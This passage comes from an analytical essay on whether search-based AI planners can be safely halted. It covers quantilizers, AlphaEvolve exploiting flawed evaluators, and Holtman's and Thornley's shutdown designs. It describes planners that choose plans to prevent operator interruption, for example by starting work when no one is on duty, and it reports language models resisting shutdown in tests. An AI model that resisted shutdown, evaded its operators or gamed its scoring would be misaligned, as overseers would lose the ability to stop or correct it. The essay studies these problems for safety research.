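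Turner and Baker instead propose a system that values the outcome rather than the grade. They compare two children, one who wants to work hard and one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds more ways to earn a high rating without working hard, whereas the first has no reason to look for any.

One commenter accepted much of the danger but not the conclusion. The commenter wrote that people may well use planning against a utility function in powerful systems, and that nobody has a candidate algorithm that can safely replace it. In the commenter's view, the nearest thing to a working answer is a very similar planner with a utility function that doesn't reward disempowering people. The commenter added that telling developers not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would work only if planning turned out not to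 be very useful or developers could be persuaded to do without it. Turner answered that he didn't want to avoid planning as such and had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks. He claimed that grading designs create an extremely hard problem that other designs wouldn't have.

Another commenter suspected that the other designs only hide the problem. If a system's own values differ slightly from what its programmer intended, it too will choose plans that the programmer would see as exploits, though by the system's own values they would be clever solutions.

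A planner that values clean kitchens for their own sake no longer takes its objective from the user. Anyone who wants the objective to remain an input has to accept a grader and then limit either how the search can exploit it or how hard the search optimizes.

### Limiting how hard the search tries

One way to limit the search is to stop at the first plan that is good enough, as Max H's pseudocode does. In the grocery example, if the target is £8, one in five correctly priced baskets meets it, and the first basket to meet it is mispriced only about once in 2,000 searches. But if the target is £50, only mispriced baskets meet it, and the search continues until it finds one. A target therefore protects the user only if it can be met by plans that don't rely on an error, and a user with an ambitious request may not know whether it can.

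A *quantilizer* does not need a target. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The builder first chooses a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The system then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under γ.

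This limits the damage from anything that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. For any hidden cost c that is never negative, its expected cost therefore satisfies

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c].

If q is 10%, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of imitating the base distribution, and if q is 1%, at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves higher expected utility.

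With q at 1%, the quantilizer chooses among the top hundredth of baskets. This group includes all the pricing mistakes, but they make up only one in a hundred of its baskets, so the shopper saves about £9.85 on average. The search that took the best of 100,000 baskets saved less than a penny. However, if q falls to one in 10,000, the quantilizer can choose only pricing mistakes.

The same reasoning applies when a program draws n plans from a base distribution and keeps the one that scores highest, since it can choose a bad plan only if it drew one. A pruning heuristic that proposes a few plans like those people make would therefore limit the evaluation errors the search can exploit, but searches usually improve by considering more plans.

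Quantilizing might also make a planner easier to halt. People who order groceries almost never start a copy of their software on another machine. If the base distribution gives that action a chance of one in a million, a quantilizer with q set to 1% takes it at most once in 10,000 times, even if the action raises the score. MIRI similarly argues that building a more powerful optimiser might be an excellent way to get a good result, but that a quantilizer will rarely do so if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution.

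Quantilization's bound is only as good as the base distribution, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where common actions often have very high or very low utility. Repetition is a particular problem for planners. A system that picks from the top 10% at each of six steps can make a particular sequence up to 10⁶ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, which leaves the bound too loose to be of much use. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this multiplication, but then the world model has to predict every step without any results from earlier steps.

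A quantilizer does little optimisation. Picking from the top fraction p is roughly the same as letting a perfect optimiser choose its strategy with log₂(1/p) bits, or about 6.6 bits when p is 1%. One critic dismissed the idea for this reason, but it isn't an objection for somebody who wants only slightly more than a skilled human could achieve. In practice, no one knows how to build a capable quantilizer. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train one is an open problem.

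### A search with a user's evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for whatever scores highest on a function the user writes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores it. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

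For most problems the researchers used a "search mode", in which the programs search for an answer instead of producing one directly. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a lighter search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to do well at the start, and those that make fine adjustments near the end.

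AlphaEvolve's objective is replaceable. Researchers including the mathematician Terence Tao applied the system to 67 problems, and preparing each took at most a few hours on average. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses outside mathematics.

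The evaluators did not always withstand the search. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some flaws came from checking a global condition at only a finite number of points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers, −sin²(πx) passes because it is 0 at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere in between. Other flaws came from using cheap language models for part of the checking. *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the same experiments, also mentions degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate answers.

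The researchers, several of them leading mathematicians, were writing evaluators for precisely stated mathematical problems. An evaluator for groceries, let alone a vaccination campaign, has to score things that nobody can state so precisely. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also runs each program and measures its output, whereas Max H's often has to score a prediction. The experiments therefore support Turner and Baker on how readily a search finds errors. They give less reason for alarm about the consequences, because the false solutions were mathematical objects that people could inspect, and the researchers could then write a stricter evaluator and run the search again.

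Two papers show how much effort goes into stricter evaluators. In *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems, the language model may rewrite only four functions. It cannot change the code that counts resources and checks results, and the evaluator recomputes every result instead of relying on what a program reports. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searches for ways to manage a language model's short-term memory. After analyzing how programs might exploit the score, it classes programs that fail its checks as invalid rather than poor.

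*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes safety research that used AlphaEvolve to design small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. This search exploited the scoring too, and in the final tests its designs improved on the starting program by less than the researchers had expected from its progress. The optimizer's curse predicts such a gap, though other things can cause one. The researchers also warn that building a good environment for the search takes a lot of work.

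Specifying the problem can take much longer than the few hours that Georgiev and colleagues needed on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that led it to valid solutions. They often learned from the search results what they had failed to specify. This is a reasonable way to work when a bad result is a useless formula, but much less so when the search has been acting on the world in the meantime.

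### LeCun's objective-driven AI

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a planner with much the same parts as Max H's. Its evaluation function is a cost that the search tries to minimize. The cost consists of an *intrinsic cost*, which the builders fix, and a *critic*, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states. LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI. The robot arm in the paper he co-authored with Assran and colleagues comes from the same line of research.

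LeCun argues that such a system is safe by construction. It acts only by minimising its cost functions, so the builders can add guardrails as further cost functions, such as one that penalises moving quickly near a person while holding a knife. A user can't bypass a guardrail with prompts, as people have often done with language models, because the guardrail is part of the calculation that selects every action.

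Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not shown how to write the intrinsic cost. In Byrnes's view, the claim that the system would be controllable and kind depends on a hard technical problem that remains unsolved. The system's critic module adds to the difficulty because it learns from past situations and may misjudge a new one, such as a plan unlike any the system has tried.

The construction guarantees that the chosen plan has a low predicted cost. That is valuable if the cost function captures the harm and the world model predicts it. But a guardrail is an evaluation function, and a search that minimises it can find plans whose harm the guardrail fails to measure, just as AlphaEvolve found functions that were negative between the test points. LeCun's design does keep the guardrails in place whatever objective the user supplies, so a careless user can't forget to include them.

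*Finding Goals in the World Model* compares its architecture to LeCun's, and its researchers also started out hopeful about keeping the parts separate. By the end of the project, one of them had come to see goals arising inside the learned components as the main problem with the approach. Another still thought the modular design might make alignment easier, but by less than he had expected.

Fixed guardrails are intrinsic costs that apply to every request, which makes them standing preferences about the world. LeCun's planner therefore does not meet the halting argument's condition that nothing in it has goals. Its builders would have to make sure that the fixed costs never favour continuing to run. A cost on obstructing people, for example, could do so if halting would leave a robot in somebody's way halfway across a road.

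## Halting the computation and halting the plan

The halting argument is about stopping a program. But by the time somebody stops it, the program may have acted on the world, or finished and left people and machines to carry out its plan.

### Three kinds of halt

Suppose a household asks a planner like Max H's to move its broadband to a cheaper provider. The plan is to cancel the old contract, order a new line and book an engineer.

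In the first case, the pruning heuristic has marked every action for prediction only. If the operator stops the search halfway, nobody has cancelled or ordered anything, and the household loses only an unfinished calculation. The halting argument covers this case, and it hardly needs its premises to do so, because a search that only computes has no means of working against the operator. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, makes this point about the game-playing program MuZero. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them from doing so. Whatever it wants, if it wants anything, therefore makes no difference. (The computing itself can have side effects, as with the chess program that used up a computer's memory.)

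In the second case, the program has already carried out part of the plan, cancelling the old contract but not yet ordering the new line. Stopping the program prevents further clicks, but the household will soon have no internet connection. Even if no part of the planner has a goal that conflicts with being halted, letting it finish might be better. An earlier action may also have made the program harder to stop.

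Max H's search also runs its branches in parallel, so a halt has to reach all of them. The pseudocode in *steering systems* covers this only in a comment, which suggests that a successful search "send a global interrupt or something" to the other branches. An operator would need a similar mechanism, and a branch could still place an order before the signal reached it.

In the third case, the search has finished, so the operator has no program left to halt. The engineer has an appointment, and the old provider's computers will cut off the line on the 30th. To stop the plan, the operator has to phone two companies, and their rules may not allow a change. If people are carrying out a printed plan, somebody has to persuade them to stop. The halting argument doesn't cover this, because it is about preferences inside a planner that is no longer running.

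### When preventing an interruption scores higher

Suppose plan A is worth 10, but operators will interrupt it with probability p, in which case it is worth nothing. Plan B first prevents the interruption, which costs 1, and is then worth 9. The expected values are

A: 10(1 − p)  B: 9.

A search that ranks plans by expected value picks B when 10(1 − p) < 9, that is, when p > 0.1.

| Chance of interruption | Expected value of A | Value of B | The search picks |
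|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 9 | A |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | either |
| 20% | 8 | 9 | B |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | B |

Like the grocery search that could bypass the operator by copying itself, the planner has no part whose goal is to keep running. This example needs only one ordinary objective, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns how many objectives favour staying on.

If a plan is worth V, its chance of interruption is p, and preventing the interruption reduces its value by c, the search selects prevention whenever p is greater than c/V. The main worry is therefore prevention that reduces the value only slightly. If V is 10, reducing c from 1 to 0.01 lowers the threshold from one in ten to one in a thousand. Prevention also needn't look like sabotage. Plan B might schedule the work for Saturday night, when no operators are on duty, without mentioning a stop button.

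Max H's pseudocode scores one predicted state at a time and stops at the first that exceeds a target, rather than calculating expected values. Suppose the target is 8 and the world model always predicts the most likely future. If p, the probability of interruption, is below 50%, the model predicts that plan A will finish, A scores 10, and the search can accept it. If p is above 50%, the model predicts the interruption, A scores 0, and the search continues until it finds a plan like B. The switch happens at a different probability than it does with expected values, but in both cases it happens because interruption lowers A's score.

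When the search only computes, plan B is just text, and an operator who notices what its first step does can reject the plan. A search that executes actions as it goes may already have taken that step before anyone tries to halt it.

### Leaving the stop button out of the predictions

One fix is to score every plan as if no interruption will occur. Plan A is then worth 10 and plan B is worth 9, so the search picks A regardless of how likely an interruption is. Yudkowsky's planning oracle similarly scores plans as if people will obey them.

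Koen Holtman, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, develops this into a general method. His agent chooses its actions in a *planning world*, a model that is deliberately wrong in one respect: pressing the stop button there has no effect on what the agent can do next. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one, where a separate rule applies:

- If the mode is "go", perform the planned action.
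- If the mode is "stop", do nothing.

Ordinary code switches the mode to "stop" if somebody presses the button, if the agent has run for more than a fixed number of steps, or if its expected score in the planning world exceeds a fixed maximum. The time limit helps if the human overseers are unable to act. The score limit is there because Holtman treats an unusually high expected score as a sign that the agent has become too powerful to supervise.

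Max H's planner would need two changes. The world model would have to predict what happens if the stop button does nothing, and the joining code would have to check the real button before executing each action.

In Holtman's design, only the agent in the planning world tries to get a high score, and the button doesn't limit its score there. The real program just performs whatever action the planning calculation returns. Holtman argues that anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent system to notice that the button limits its score, and to remove it, is confusing the planning world with the real one.

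An older approach, called indifference, adds a balancing term to the score. In the example, plan A would still receive its 10 points if it were interrupted, so its expected value would be 10 at every p. Holtman used a balancing term in an earlier design for an agent whose objective people can update. He shows that counterfactual planning produces the same behaviour in that agent, and he finds the planning world easier to interpret.

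The updating problem also affects a planner with a replaceable objective. Holtman imagines an agent that receives its scoring rule through a terminal. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a new rule that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points for anything. If the agent scores future events by whatever rule the terminal will then contain, it enters the new rule, and it will fight people for the terminal even if it has only a 1% chance of winning. If it scores future events by the current rule, it gains nothing by changing the rule, so it makes paperclips.

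Max H's search already scores every state with the function the user supplied at the start. But if the world model predicts that the user will change the request halfway through, the search may favour plans that prevent the change, as it favoured plan B. The planning world would therefore have to leave out changes of objective as well as interruptions.

### What the repair leaves out

In the planning world, the stop button has no effect even when it works, so breaking it does not in itself raise or lower a plan's ranking. A planner that closes idle browser tabs to speed up its work might therefore close the one from which the operator controls it. Holtman gives the example of a paperclip maker that takes the control terminal apart for scrap metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby.

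*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes three other ways for the repair to fail:

- The agent has another reason to control the button. For instance, it might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips. The model includes people who think as real people do, so it may predict that threats work better if the agent blocks access to the button first.
- The world model is wrong, so an action that looks harmless in the planning world damages the real button.
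- The agent tries random actions in order to learn, and one of them damages the button.

A designer can reduce the first risk by penalising any approach to the protected equipment. If the agent could gain at most B by tampering, and sensors trigger a penalty of 200B when they detect it, then a plan with a 99% chance of escaping detection has an expected penalty of 1% × 200B = 2B, so it isn't worth trying. But like LeCun's fixed guardrails, the penalty would give the planner a standing preference, although this one would help the operator. Holtman says that none of these precautions can provably reduce the risk to zero, and recommends using several at once.

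The repair also hides information that matters in the second case of halting. Suppose plan C cancels the old broadband line before ordering the new one, and plan D orders the new line first and pays for both for a few weeks. C is worth 10 if it finishes, but −100 if an interruption leaves an elderly resident's emergency alarm without a connection. D is worth 9 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of interruption, the expected values are

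C: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1  D: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

A search with accurate predictions picks D, but one that assumes no interruption picks C, because it compares 10 with 9. This assumption keeps the planner from preparing for interruptions as well as from preventing them.

*Paying the corrigibility tax* describes a check that would help. Before the program executes any action, the world model predicts what would happen if the planner did nothing afterwards. If the results at several later times score too low, the program stops. This check would catch plan C before it cancelled the old line. It is also compatible with Holtman's repair. The main calculation assumes no halt will come, and the check assumes one comes immediately, so a plan can't improve its result in either by changing the real probability of a halt.

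The check is much less useful in the third case, because a plan may score well after the planner stops if something else is continuing it. If the search has started a second program on another website, the world model may predict that this program will finish the job, so the plan passes the check.

Stopping the main agent doesn't automatically stop other agents it has built, which Holtman calls the sub-agent problem. Those agents are unlikely to have stop buttons of their own, because adding one doesn't improve the main agent's score. His limit on the expected score might stop the main agent before it finishes building a very powerful helper, but he regards the general problem of stopping all such helpers in an emergency as unsolved. The repair removes one reason for building them, since a planner that doesn't account for interruptions doesn't need a copy as insurance against them. It might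 still build one to get the work done faster.

### Systems that do have goals

Most of the theory of shutdown is about agents with goals of their own. An early formal treatment is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others. It asks for more than an agent that merely tolerates being turned off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its four conditions:

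1. The agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down as the system changes.

The halting argument covers only part of the first condition. A planner with no preference about being halted has no reason to resist when somebody presses the stop button, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

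*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason for an agent with goals not to disable its off switch. The agent's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the agent instead proposes the action and lets the person switch it off, and the person always judges correctly, the bad cases become 0 and the expected value is 6, so the agent does best by letting the person decide.

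This advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, no better than acting without asking. The advantage also disappears if the agent is already certain that the action is good. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) that an agent of this kind might not defer to the person.

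A planner with a user-supplied evaluation function is like an agent that is certain of its objective. The function is the objective by definition, so an operator who presses stop gives the search no information about which states should score highly. To use the reasoning of the off-switch game, the designer would have to give the planner several possible evaluation functions and have it treat the operator's behaviour as evidence about which one the user meant. This would make the design less simple, because the planner would then optimise an estimate of what the user wants.

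Thornley asks what happens when an agent can influence its own shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves three theorems, which say roughly that:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause this.
- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
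- A patient agent will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The third theorem resembles the choice of plan B, which gives up 1 to secure 9. Thornley's results cover more kinds of agent than those of Soares and colleagues, which are about agents that maximise expected utility. They still depend on conditions, including that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so Thornley uses the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution.

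Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. The first theorem is about what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. The agent may still comply when asked, just as a dog may prefer to eat something it has found but drop it when told to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects human wishes cares whether it is defying one. Thorstad argues that predicting a catastrophe requires assuming that the agent will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, and that this assumption needs its own defence.

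This reply doesn't apply to a goal-free planner. Such a planner takes account of people's wishes only if the evaluation function records them, and a function about broadband won't include a request to stop. Without goals, the planner has no bad goals, but it also lacks the concern for people that Thorstad expects to restrain an agent.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) study goals that an agent picks up in training. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in the training situations. They consider a new situation in which shutting down is one option. For each goal that favours shutting down, swapping two of its rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. Because many such swaps are possible, most of the goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that training constrains behaviour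 in new situations more than this assumes. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. In a planner, this dispute applies to the pruning heuristic, since the user supplies the evaluation function directly.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent lasts

Thornley's own solution is to drop the condition that an agent's preferences are *complete*. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, slightly improving one will make the agent prefer it. Such an agent could be neutral about shutdown only if its prospects were exactly as good with shutdown as without it. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after the improvement. For example, someone might be unable to choose between careers in medicine and music, and still be unable to choose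 after the hospital offers an extra £100 a year.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies this to the length of an agent's life. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. The agent may prefer a week in which it makes more money for its user to a week in which it makes less, but it has no preference between any week and any month, however profitable the month. "No preference" here means the agent chooses between the two at random.

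Together with some other conditions, this leads to what Thornley calls Neutrality+. The agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. It therefore acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. When it compares plan A with plan B, it looks at the lives in which both run to the end, where A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, so it won't choose B to make such a life more likely.

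Thornley's approach is very close to Holtman's repair, but it changes a different part of the system. Holtman gives the planner a false model and leaves its objective alone, whereas Thornley's agent can know exactly how likely a shutdown is, but its preferences don't depend on that probability. A builder can edit a planner's model if the model represents the button as a separate, readable part. If the planner is one large trained network, training its preferences may be the only practical option.

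Trainers produce such preferences by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. They also prevent the agent from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley considers this easier than teaching an agent never to resist shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgments. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by pleasing the user.

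One objection is that other parties could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan at the start and keep to it. Some philosophers consider keeping to such a plan irrational, but he points out that an engineer only needs it to be possible.

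Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), using both language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning. As Thorstad reports, the latter moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The researchers measured how evenly an agent chose between lengths with

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

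where L is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. The second measure, Usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both.

Thorstad argues that an agent gives up a lot by choosing each game length equally often. Suppose the best possible score is 1 coin in the short game and 99 in the long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and always collects every coin it can, gets 50 coins on average. An ordinary agent that always delays its shutdown gets 99. Both have perfect Usefulness, because the measure does not involve comparing short games with long ones. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness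 in the ordinary sense.

The trained agent also presses the delay button about half the time in such a game, since being neutral about shutdown doesn't keep it from pressing. Thornley's argument for real settings depends on Neutrality+, under which the agent won't give up anything for a better chance of staying on. An agent that can delay its shutdown without giving up anything is a harder case, and such opportunities could be common. For example, the agent could start work when nobody is on duty.

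### The corrigibility tax

Max H tries to add restrictions to the tree search instead of training an agent to have special preferences. *Paying the corrigibility tax* proposes ways to build into the design many of the principles from a list that Yudkowsky wrote for a work of fiction. Max H concludes that this may be straightforward but would make the system much less capable, and calls the loss a "corrigibility tax". A restricted system would also probably take longer to build than an unrestricted one of equal ability.

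The table gives the main additions. Max H states some of the costs, and the others follow from what each addition does.

| Principle | Addition to the search | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taskishness | Give it only bounded tasks, starting with small ones | It can't pursue open-ended objectives |
| Mild optimisation | Use an evaluation function that many states satisfy, find several different plans and pick one at random | The user has to define success precisely in advance |
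| Bounded utilities and probabilities | Make the pruning heuristic explain its estimates, and have a second model and some people check them | More computation and reviewers' time |
| Low impact | Reject an action if the predicted future is too different from the present | It loses plans with large benefits, and "different" is hard to define |
| Operator-looping | Let the search ask its operators for advice and have them check some scores | The rest of the search waits for an answer |
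| Whitelisting | Have another model reject plans outside approved fields | It loses good plans from other fields |
| Behaviourism | Check that no part predicts other minds in accurate detail | This may exclude the most capable models |

Two of these additions would make the planner easier to halt, though Max H doesn't propose them for that reason. Mild optimisation requires the search to find all its candidate plans before it executes anything. An operator who intervenes during that time is stopping a pure computation, which is the easiest case to halt. However, the search can then no longer use observations to correct its predictions, which was the reason for letting it act early. The random choice also works somewhat like a quantilizer, since a plan that prevents interruption is no longer chosen just because it has the highest score.

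Behaviourism could remove the problem of plan B. If the world model can't predict people in detail, it probably can't predict that the operators will interrupt, so plan A keeps its score of 10. Such a model would be little use for planning a vaccination campaign, though, because the result depends on how people respond.

Max H doubts that the two proposals for low impact capture the whole idea, and calls the proposal for *conservatism* (preferring ordinary methods to exotic ones) unsatisfying. The post gives no code for the additions, and Max H expects them to fail if a component has goals of its own.

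For several principles, including "shutdownability/abortability", the post says only "Left as an exercise". Shutdownability means that the system should let people switch it off, and should build off-switches into its machines and plans so that people can reduce their effects. According to Max H, the exercises are principles that either lacked a good solution or seemed straightforward and repetitive, but the post doesn't say which applies to shutdownability.

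Max H's later halting argument partly answers the first part. The second part remains an exercise, and it is the part that matters once the search has acted. For the broadband plan, the planner would have to choose contracts the household can cancel, or keep the old service running until the new line works. These choices cost money, so the search will make them only if the evaluation function rewards them or a separate rule requires them.

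### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models in experiments first published in 2025. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Researchers disagree about what these rates mean. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions could explain the behaviour without any drive for self-preservation. When they made the instructions clearer, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from a single model, and that nothing in the task would have caused significant harm.

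Newer models resist much less often, but they still sometimes do. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report in *ShutdownMod* that seven models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the setting, and that the highest rate for one model was 11.7%. Rates were mostly higher when the models could not check who had sent the request, reaching 47.5% for one model. The models' stated reasons included unfinished work and doubts about the sender's authority, but these may not be the real causes.

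These results bear on a planner that uses a language model as its pruning heuristic, because a model that tends to finish tasks may still do so in that role. It might propose a Saturday night start even when the evaluation function doesn't reward avoiding the operators. Holtman's repair wouldn't prevent this, because it changes the world model's predictions and the heuristic could propose such a step without using them. If the heuristic also marks the step for execution, the program carries it out before any comparison of scores could reject it.

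The results are much weaker evidence about the whole design. The models could decline a request to stop, whereas an operator can stop Max H's program without sending the heuristic a request, by ending the process that runs the joining code. A model that refuses every request to stop would still be easy to halt if it only returned lists of actions to a program that somebody else controlled. Conversely, a heuristic that always complied could still be part of a planner that picks plan B, because the planner chooses by comparing scores. Testing the whole planner would mean giving it tasks that operators are likely to interrupt, and checking whether its plans change as interruptions become more likely.
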